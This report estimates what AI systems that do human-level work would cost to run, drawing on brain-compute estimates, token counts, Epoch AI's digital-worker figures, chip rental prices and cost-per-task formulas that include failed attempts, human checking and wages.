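# What human-level AI would cost to run, and when it becomes affordable

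## Training, inference and why running costs matter

The running cost of an AI system is the cost of using it once its developer has finished building it. Each answer, line of code or step of a longer task takes computation on specialised chips, which someone has to pay for. For most software, such as a word processor, one more user costs the maker next to nothing. An hour of a person's work done by an AI system could cost a few cents or thousands of dollars, and the number of hours available depends on how many chips exist. Estimating the cost and the number of hours requires some terms, mostly from the engineering of language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT.

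### Tokens and FLOP

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters or three-quarters of a word per token, so a 300-word page is roughly 400 tokens. The user supplies input tokens, and the model writes output tokens.

The chips do arithmetic on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. One such operation is a FLOP. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page on the legal terms used in the EU's AI Act, defines a FLOP as any mathematical operation or assignment involving these numbers. FLOP totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or OOM.

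FLOP counts an amount of arithmetic, while FLOP/s is a speed. Authors often write both as "FLOPs", so it helps to check which one a figure refers to. The EU uses 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute as a threshold in regulating AI models. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need 10¹⁰ seconds, a little over 300 years, to do that much arithmetic. Ten thousand such machines, working together with no loss of efficiency, would need less than twelve days.

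### Paying once and paying every time

Training, the process that produces a model, has two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next word in enormous quantities of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right word slightly more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the others. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

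Inference means using the finished model, for instance to plan a trip or fix a program. The weights stay fixed, and the model computes its output token by token. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs seven cents. A million such requests cost $70,000 and ten million cost $700,000, but the cost of training the model is the same in both cases.

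Developers pay for training repeatedly because they keep training new models, and the final training run is only part of what they spend on each one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch AI also found that final training runs took a minority of the research compute budget at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. This changes little for estimates of running costs, because a developer has spent all of that money before the first customer arrives. However, extra training compute does raise running costs somewhat, because models trained with more compute generally have more weights, and more weights mean more arithmetic for every token.

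In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Oxford University researcher Toby Ord compared pre-training to sending an employee through high school, university and perhaps graduate school, and inference to the time the employee then spends on a particular job. An employer who wants a better report for a client can look for someone with more schooling, or give a current employee 100 minutes to write it instead of ten. The schooling helps with every later report, but the employer has to pay for the extra 90 minutes each time.

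### Reasoning models

For most of the past decade, developers improved their models by making training runs larger. Those models answered immediately, without drafting or revising. Developers train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, usually called the chain of thought.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with replies adapted from real systems to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning immediately answers that it is a sugar cube, then interprets each line to fit. The reasoning model first goes through the lines, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them and settles on the coffee bean. Its answer is better, but it generated much more text to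 reach it.

The historical starting point is o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The announcement includes two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-problem mathematics exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States. The first shows accuracy rising as OpenAI uses more compute to train the model by reinforcement learning. The second shows it rising as the model uses more compute on each question, with training unchanged. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise means that accuracy keeps improving, but each further gain takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took.

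The same post gives scores on the 2024 exams that illustrate the second chart. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without this kind of reasoning, solved 12% of the problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. All three o1 results come from the same trained model. Going from one attempt to 1,000 raised its average from 11.1 problems out of 15 to 13.9, but required something like a thousand times the output.

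OpenAI saw a similar effect in programming. It trained o1 further on competition problems and entered the resulting model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, in subjects where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Additional inference helps most on that kind of task, so the results don't settle how far inference can replace training in general.

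Two years later, the amount of reasoning is an ordinary setting on a commercial product. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* describes effort levels from none to extra high, depending on the model, and says that a model may write anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response. The user does not see these tokens but pays for them as output. In the guide's example, 1,024 of a reply's 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. At GPT-6 Astra's price, the whole reply would cost about six cents, and the part the user reads would cost less than one.

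The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a piece of work, because a model with a low price may generate far more tokens than a more expensive one to finish the same task. OpenAI's list prices for output range from $0.40 to $600 per million tokens, and the company advises customers to compare the total cost of completing representative tasks.

### What an arrival date leaves out

Forecasts of human-level AI usually give a date, or the probability that such a system will exist by a certain year. Such forecasts leave open how much one unit of the system's work would cost and how many units could run at the same time.

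A forecast of when AI will first do human-level work could be met by systems with very different running costs. If the first such system costs 10 cents an hour, Ord expects companies to try to shift all kinds of jobs onto it. If it costs $10,000 an hour, he thinks it might not affect very much at first.

Once a developer has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that there would be millions of copies. But that number depends on how much computation each copy uses. If a model needs a hundred times more inference for each task, the same chips can handle only one-hundredth as many tasks.

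A system could also be cheap to run and still be hard to get, because the supply of chips is limited at any given moment and much of it is already in use. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the common unit for counting AI hardware). Those chips had to handle inference for around a billion users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that worldwide demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

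### Human-level, one job at a time

Neither question can be answered until "human-level" is defined, and the literature does not agree on a definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures artificial general intelligence (AGI) against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The tests would cover ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and a system's score on each would be its place in the distribution of human results.

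*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises the more basic objection that people differ too much from one another for "the level of a human" to be a fixed point, and that there is no agreed set of tasks or fixed budget of resources for the comparison. The missing budget matters for cost because without one, a system that matches a person using one chip and a system that needs ten thousand chips both count as human-level.

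AI abilities are uneven, which researchers call jaggedness. When o1 beat experts with doctorates on a set of hard science questions, OpenAI cautioned that this did not make it more capable than a PhD in all respects. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts an experiment with 758 consultants. Those who used a language model did much better on tasks within the model's abilities, and worse on a task of similar difficulty outside them. Developers have long since replaced that model, and the boundary has moved, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes leading systems as excelling on difficult benchmarks while failing at some basic tasks. An average over many abilities hides this unevenness, which matters to an employer who needs specific tasks done.

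Ord suggests asking about one job at a time, which suits a cost estimate well. A system is human-level at a job if running some amount of it can do the work as well as a competent professional. The amount needed to do that work in the same working time as the professional is one human-equivalent worker. The definition includes time because, as Burnell and colleagues point out, a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Cost is not part of the definition because it is what this report estimates.

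On this definition, human-level AI arrives at different times for different jobs. A system may reach the standard for translating manuals years before it reaches the one for running a building site. A high score on a cognitive test can't settle whether a system has reached the standard for a given job. Burnell and colleagues themselves say that such tests are no substitute for trying a system out on the actual work.

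### The steps of an estimate

For any one job, an estimate goes through six steps:

1. Work out how much compute one human-equivalent worker needs while it is running, in FLOP/s or in tokens per hour.
2. Turn that compute into a cost per task and divide it by what a person would earn for the same task. The result is the cost ratio, and above 1 the person is cheaper.
3. Ask how much of the system's ability comes from its training and how much from extra inference at each use, because a developer can to some extent buy the same performance either way.
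4. Project how fast the price of a fixed capability falls, meaning the lowest price at which any available model reaches the performance the job requires.
5. Count the chips available for inference and divide by the number that one worker occupies.
6. Calculate the delay between the first system that can do the job and the time when both its price and the supply of chips allow wide use.

The later steps depend on the first, so an error there affects all of them. If a human-equivalent worker needs ten times the compute the estimate assumed, each task costs ten times as much and the same chips run a tenth as many workers.

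## Estimating the compute one human-equivalent worker needs

Some researchers estimate the compute one human-equivalent worker needs by starting from the human brain. Others work out how many tokens an hour of human thinking would take, or look at how much compute AI agents used on tasks that people were also timed on. The estimates range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a factor of 100,000, so it matters which method produced a given number.

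### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain does every cognitive job that people do, so it is the obvious thing to measure. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software.

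Carlsmith put most weight on a method based on the signals between brain cells. Neurons send one another electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. A simple model of how one spike affects the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the biology is more complicated. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

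The calculation leaves out chemical signals between cells, the activity of cells other than neurons, and most of what happens when the brain learns. Carlsmith expects learning to fit within the same range and the other signals to add little, because they are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. Neuroscience can't yet confirm either judgement. One research group's very detailed model of a single neuron would imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a program that doesn't simulate individual neurons might need less than 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones.

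As a check, Carlsmith also looked at parts of the brain whose work computers can partly imitate. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people recognise about ten images a second, so running it at human speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's, and matching human performance fully would take 100 times the classifier's compute. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The estimate depends heavily on these two assumptions, which he calls "very made-up".

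Estimates based on the retina also vary widely. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does 10⁹ calculations a second, assuming its job is to detect edges and motion. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling Moravec's figure to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second, while scaling the networks' figure gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, but nobody has shown that predicting its output requires as much computation as the networks use.

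Physics sets a rough upper limit on the compute needed to match the brain. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7×10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. The brain doesn't have to work by ordinary FLOP, so this isn't a strict limit, but several of the experts Carlsmith spoke to were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

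Overall, he thinks that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the job needs more than 10²¹. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates.

Running costs based on Carlsmith's estimate may be too high for two reasons. First, he estimated an amount of compute that would be enough, which may be well above the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to see whether you have enough for a new one. That many would be enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Second, the estimate covers everything a brain can do, and a system that only has to process insurance claims might need much less.

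### From the brain to the size of a model

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, used his work to forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), centred its estimate of the model's running compute on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. Epoch AI explains a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. A model that uses a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but also reads a thousand times as fast uses the same compute per subjective second as a person.

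Cotra's 10¹⁶ is ten times her central figure for the brain. She added the factor of ten because the neural network designs of 2020 seemed to her less sophisticated than the brain.

Cotra then used the running compute to estimate how many parameters (weights) the model would have. Neural networks typically do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. She estimated that a model working at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 times a second, which roughly fits how often synapses fire, how fast people speak and read, and human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model using 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on about 3×10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

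Real models have turned out much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters to produce each token. Cotra's central model is at least a thousand times larger, though a model may hold more parameters than it uses on any one token. GPT-5 is not transformative in Cotra's sense, so its size doesn't refute her estimate. But it could already complete some programming tasks that take a person an hour, using far less arithmetic than the brain comparison would suggest.

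### Counting tokens

A language model runs once for every token it writes. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per run, so a token costs about two FLOP per parameter. Many large models send each token through only some of their parameters, and only these active parameters count. The compute for one worker is therefore:

FLOP/s per worker = tokens per second × 2 × active parameters

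For GPT-5, Epoch AI's range of active parameters gives 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token. Estimating how many tokens a person's work amounts to is harder. Cotra gives typical speeds of slightly more than one word a second for typing, 2.5 for speaking and 4 for reading. At three-quarters of a word per token, these speeds equal roughly 5,000, 12,000 and 19,000 tokens an hour.

People also think without typing or speaking, and much of the value of their work comes from that thinking. Epoch AI therefore uses a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or about 30,000 tokens an hour. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed that a person's internal monologue runs at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used ten words a second, or about 48,000 tokens an hour, as a deliberate overestimate. The choice among these benchmarks can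 change the compute estimate by a factor of eight.

At Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed, a worker needs about 8.3 tokens a second. Multiplying that by GPT-5's FLOP per token gives between 8×10¹¹ and 5×10¹² FLOP/s, which is less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's compute.

### Epoch AI's seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI used this method to estimate how many digital workers OpenAI could run on tasks that AI could already do. It first calculated how many tokens OpenAI could produce, in two ways.

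The first estimate started from hardware. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second started from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who use the models through their own software, this comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

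Epoch AI then divided the 19 trillion tokens by the number one worker uses in an eight-hour day. At the speed of human thought, a worker uses 240,000 tokens a day, so 19 trillion would cover about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI also made an estimate using software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents and records how long people need for the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would cover 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

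From these inputs, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An interval this wide is reasonable because several of the inputs come from press reports or from guesses about a model whose size OpenAI does not publish.

On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person thinking for the same hour. The token method can include this ratio as a multiplier, though it is likely to vary by job. GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, so the multiplier there is below 1. For a job at the edge of a model's ability, where it tries many approaches and abandons most of them, the multiplier could be much higher than 33.

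### Measuring from finished tasks

If agents have already done the job, or something close to it, it is simpler to look at how much compute they used. The blogger caseymilkweed did this with METR's results in *Compute as People*. Agents did roughly what took people 13 hours with about $80 of model use, at the prices developers charged, or around $6 per human hour. Since $6 is about half the hourly rent of an H100, the blogger concluded that half an hour of one H100 matches an hour of expert labour.

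Converting token prices into a number of chips is the least reliable step. Token prices and chip rents both include the seller's profit and overheads, and these may not cancel out. The figure also covers only tasks that models already solve. An agent that succeeds half the time uses twice the compute for each success, and someone still has to check which attempts succeeded.

Counting tokens directly avoids the problem with prices, but leaving out the tokens an agent reads could make the estimate far too low. *Compute as People* also cites records of eight-hour agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On average, an agent wrote about 499,000 tokens per run and read about 29 million, because it reread its instructions, earlier steps and results before each new action. If every input token needed as much arithmetic as an output token, the run would take about 60 times as much compute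 as the output alone. In practice, the developer can store the results of earlier reading and reuse them, which avoids much of this computation but takes up memory. Any estimate for an agent therefore needs a stated assumption about how input tokens are treated.

The human side of the comparison can be just as uncertain. METR has tried to estimate the human work behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. The Decoder's article *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that both approaches gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. METR stresses that the number is very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their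 time on ideas that didn't work, which is normal in research, so the total for humans should include that time, just as the total for agents should include their failed attempts.

### Converting FLOP/s into chips

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak. At that rate, a worker that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes one H100, and one that needs 10¹⁷ takes a hundred. If each worker needs only 10¹³, a hundred can share one chip.

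Chips rarely run at their peak speed. At that speed, 480,000 H100s could do about 4×10²⁵ FLOP a day, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's inference chips do only 10²⁵. Each chip therefore averages about 2.4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a quarter of its peak. At this rate, reaching Carlsmith's central figure takes four H100s instead of one.

| Estimate | FLOP/s for one worker | H100s at peak | H100s at a quarter of peak |
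|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low end (Carlsmith) | 10¹³ | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Brain, central (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 4 |
| Brain, high end (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 400 |
| Transformative model, central (Cotra) | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 40 |
| GPT-5 at human thinking speed | 8×10¹¹ to 5×10¹² | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.003 to 0.02 |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 3×10¹² to 2×10¹⁴ | 0.003 to 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.7 |

The half an H100 in *Compute as People* and Epoch AI's median both fall in the last row. If seven million workers each work eight hours a day, about 2.3 million are working at any moment. If they share 480,000 chips, each uses about a fifth of a chip.

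### Why the answers differ so much

Epoch AI compared its result with the brain method and wrote that if a worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would support around 100,000 workers, about 500 times fewer than its own estimate. But Epoch's own numbers give a gap of only about 60 times, since it estimated seven million digital workers and the brain calculation gives about 116,000. The two counts also assume different working days, because the simulated brains run for 24 hours and the digital workers for eight. Putting the brains on eight-hour shifts triples their number to about 350,000 and reduces the gap to about 20 times.

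A 20-fold gap is not surprising, because the two methods define the work so differently. Carlsmith estimated how much compute would be enough for anything a brain can do, including seeing and learning on the job. GPT-5 did only selected software tasks, which it could complete mostly by writing text. Part of the gap may be a real difference in efficiency, since the brain is made of slow cells and evolved through gradual changes to earlier brains. Part of it probably comes from the choice of tasks. Agents may use more tokens per human hour as they take on work that is harder for them, and the models may also get larger.

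For a job that some system already does, the best evidence of the compute needed is the measured number of tokens it uses and the size of the model. Estimates of the brain's compute add little there. They are more useful for jobs that no system can yet do, because there is nothing to measure. Even then, they work better for catching wildly wrong estimates than for forecasting, since Carlsmith's plausible range alone spans a factor of ten thousand.

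### Speed and working hours

AI agents often work faster than people, and this advantage is easy to count twice. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a thinly sourced blog analysis from early 2026, gives leading agents an output of about 100 tokens a second, 12 times Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed. If the tokens were worth the same, one copy at that speed would do the work of 12 people. It would also use 12 times as many FLOP/s as a copy running at human speed, so the compute for each task would be the same. Dividing the available compute by what a human-speed worker needs already gives the number of human-equivalent workers, and multiplying by 12 for speed would make that number 12 times too high. Serving a model very fast can even increase the compute each task needs, because the chips then handle fewer requests together.

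The speed advantage also depends on the job. An agent that programs faster than a person can be slower than a clerk at filling in forms. According to the same analysis, agents that operate ordinary desktop software need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a person, and each step takes longer as the task goes on.

A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so chips that run one human-equivalent worker all week do the work of 4.2 employees. Some estimates already include these extra hours. Epoch AI divided a full day's tokens by an eight-hour working day, so its figure of 7 million includes them. *Compute as People* counted work done per hour, and found enough chips worldwide for 8 million hours of labour every hour, or about 1% of the world's billion knowledge workers. The same chips would match about 34 million people working 40-hour weeks, or more than 3%. The extra hours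 help only if some work can wait until night or there are customers in other time zones.

### When memory is the limit

Counting FLOP assumes that a chip can get the numbers it needs as fast as it can do arithmetic on them. Carlsmith acknowledges this assumption and says that factors other than arithmetic often limit AI systems and brain simulations. He cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the connections in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate them at every time step.

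Cotra's central model illustrates that a human-equivalent worker can need far more chips for memory than for arithmetic. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, one copy needs the arithmetic of ten H100s at peak. But its 3×10¹⁴ parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 300 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 3,750 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. Running even one worker therefore requires all 3,750 chips. The same chips could do the arithmetic for up to 375 workers at a time, so the cost per worker could still come down to that of ten chips.

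Smaller models fit on far fewer chips, but memory speed still limits them. Chips have to read the model's parameters from memory each time they produce a token, and their arithmetic units may sit idle in the meantime. Epoch AI notes that memory speed is usually the limit when a model writes with a long context, though not while it is first reading that context. Agents that have been working for hours have long contexts, so for them it is safer to start from the tokens per second that real chips produce. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* gives a peak of about 3,000 tokens per second for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s but have more and faster memory. If each token took as much arithmetic as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, that server would be using between 4% and 23% of its rated FLOP/s.

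## Turning compute into a cost per task and comparing it with a wage

Chip prices let us convert the compute that one human-equivalent worker needs into a cost per hour. The cost of a finished task is harder to work out, because some attempts fail and somebody usually has to check the results.

### The cost of an hour

The hourly cost of running one copy is:

cost per hour = chips per copy × rental price per chip-hour ÷ share of peak performance achieved

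Chips per copy is the number of chips a copy would need if they ran at peak speed. A copy that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need one H100. If H100s rent for $3 an hour and achieve 30% of their peak speed, the copy needs 3.3 of them and costs $10 an hour. At the same price and utilization, a copy that would need 100 chips at peak speed costs $1,000 an hour.

Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, therefore gives a cost of 10 cents to $1,000 an hour. GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks gives about 3 cents to $2. Dividing by 30% only makes sense when the chip count comes from FLOP/s. An estimate based on the tokens per second that real chips produce already includes the losses that the 30% accounts for, so dividing would make the cost more than three times too high.

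The $3 is close to what an H100 rents for in late 2026. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published by Akash, which rents out H100s, puts most on-demand prices between $2 and $7 an hour and cites a market median near $3.39. Amazon charges $5.97 for prepaid capacity, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of only $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, but that group includes older models such as the A100. Newer chips have a median of $5.45 and do more work per hour, so a fair comparison uses the price per unit of compute. At H100 rental prices of $2 to $7 an hour, the $10 worker costs $7 to $23 an hour.

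The assumed rent can change a published estimate substantially. For example, caseymilkweed converted $6 of model use into half an hour of an H100, which implies a rent of about $12 an hour. At $3.39 an hour, $6 rents an H100 for about an hour and three-quarters.

### List price or the developer's own cost

Most people who use AI models pay the developer's list price per token rather than renting chips. That price also has to cover research, staff and profit. An eight-chip H200 server that writes 3,000 tokens a second produces 10.8 million tokens an hour. At $3 an hour per chip, the server costs $24 an hour to rent, or about $2.20 per million tokens. OpenAI's September price for GPT-6 Astra was $50 per million output tokens. The gap suggests that list prices can be far above the cost of renting chips, but it doesn't measure OpenAI's profit margin, because 3,000 tokens a second is a peak figure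 and OpenAI doesn't publish how large Astra is.

A company deciding whether to buy AI work should use the list price. A developer running its own model for its own research should use the cost of the chips, plus whatever it could have earned by selling time on them to customers.

In September, GPT-6 Astra had the same prices as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for new input and for output, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The two also tied on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. But Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, mainly because Astra wrote fewer tokens, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Anthropic cut the price by a fifth for the next version, Fable 5.2, but its average cost on the same index was $26.54 per task, according to O'Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark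 but runs at batch speed* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index from time to time, which may explain part of the increase. Fable 5.2 also wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median competing model.

The cost of running an agent also depends on the price of rereading input. Developers charge less for input they have already processed and stored. In September, stored input cost $1 per million tokens for Astra and 25 cents for Fable 5.1, compared with $10 for new input. At Astra's prices, the average RE-Bench run would cost about $315 if all 29 million of its input tokens were new, and about $54 if they all came from storage, or $32 with Fable 5.1. A real run uses both kinds of input, so its cost falls somewhere in between.

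### The cost of a finished task

An attempt costs money whether or not it works. If a firm repeats a task until the result is good enough, the average cost is:

cost per completed task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose an AI company charges a firm $4 per attempt at a task, a person spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt, and half the attempts succeed. The firm needs two attempts on average, at $14 each, so a completed task costs $28. Only $8 of that goes to the AI company, so halving its price would reduce the total to $24.

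The firm might instead give each failed task to an employee. If the employee costs $60 per task, the firm always pays $14 and pays another $60 half the time, for an average of $44. Retrying is cheaper here, but both approaches have the same break-even point. An attempt plus its check has to cost less than the success rate multiplied by the employee's cost per task, which is $30 in this case.

The cost of human checking can change which model is cheaper. The news site VentureBeat put five kinds of bug into a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave four models three attempts at each. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports the results, with failed attempts included in the costs. The last column adds a hypothetical $10 of human checking for each of a model's 15 attempts.

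| Model | Attempts passed | Total model cost | Cost per pass | Cost per pass with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | $89 | $8.90 | $23.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | $29 | $3.22 | $19.89 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | $10 | $2.00 | $32.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | $1 | $0.25 | $37.75 |

DeepSeek's model is by far the cheapest when checking is free and the most expensive when a person has to check every attempt. The test is too small to rank the two Anthropic models. The fourth column applies when an automatic test can tell whether a bug is fixed. Work such as a legal memo usually needs a person to read it.

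Human checkers also miss errors. When human experts graded part of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, they agreed with each other only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. If the checker in the $28 example misses one failure in ten and each missed failure does $200 of damage, the average cost of an attempt rises by $10 and the cost of a correct result rises to $48.

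Somebody also has to prepare the task. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the tasks in GDPval and two similar benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained. In an office, an employee may have to collect the files and write down what the client wants before an agent can start. This happens once per task, so its cost is added to the formula's result. Half an hour at $60 an hour would raise a $28 result to $58.

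Companies sometimes advertise a cost ratio that leaves all of this out. Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval comparisons at less than 1% of the cost. If a task costs $400 when a person does it and $4 when the model does, the ratio is 0.01. But if checking each attempt takes $50 worth of someone's time and 70.9% of attempts are acceptable, a completed task costs about $76. The ratio is then 0.19, which still makes the model about five times cheaper than the person.

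### Whose wage

If the $28 task takes a person an hour, its cost ratio depends on who that person is.

METR compared its agents with a Google engineer paid $143.61 an hour. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives median US pay of $133,000 a year for software engineers and about $70,000 for writers, or $66.50 and about $35 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. Freelance work can cost less. Austin County News Online reports that the Remote Labor Index, a test made of 240 real freelance projects, covers more than 6,000 hours of work worth $140,000. That is about $23 an hour.

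| Person the AI would replace | Hourly cost | Cost ratio of the $28 task |
|---|---|---|
| Google engineer | $143.61 | 0.19 |
| Median US software engineer | $66.50 | 0.42 |
| Median US writer | $35 | 0.80 |
| Freelancer in the Remote Labor Index | $23 | 1.2 |

The cost of using AI for a task should be compared with the wage of the person who would otherwise do it, plus what the employer pays for benefits and office space. A high wage makes AI look cheap, so a comparison with a salary from a top technology company is a poor guide to most jobs.

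Waiting also costs money if the employee can't do anything else in the meantime. Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic sells a mode that is 2.5 times faster at double the price, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If the whole task speeds up by that much, paying another $26.54 saves 27 minutes, or about $30 of a median software engineer's time.

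### What an average hides

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the cost per completed task only if each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. Briefly's *AI agents failed at real-world consulting tasks* reports that agents tested by Mercor, an AI training company, completed less than 25% of consulting, banking and legal tasks on the first try and 40% within eight tries. If every attempt at every task had a 25% chance of success, the agents would have completed about 90% within eight tries.

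The failures were concentrated in tasks the agents couldn't do, so retrying them mostly wasted money. Out of 100 tasks, the 60 that never succeeded would use 480 attempts. At $14 an attempt, that is $6,720, or $168 for each of the 40 tasks that did succeed. Dividing $14 by a 25% success rate gives only $56.

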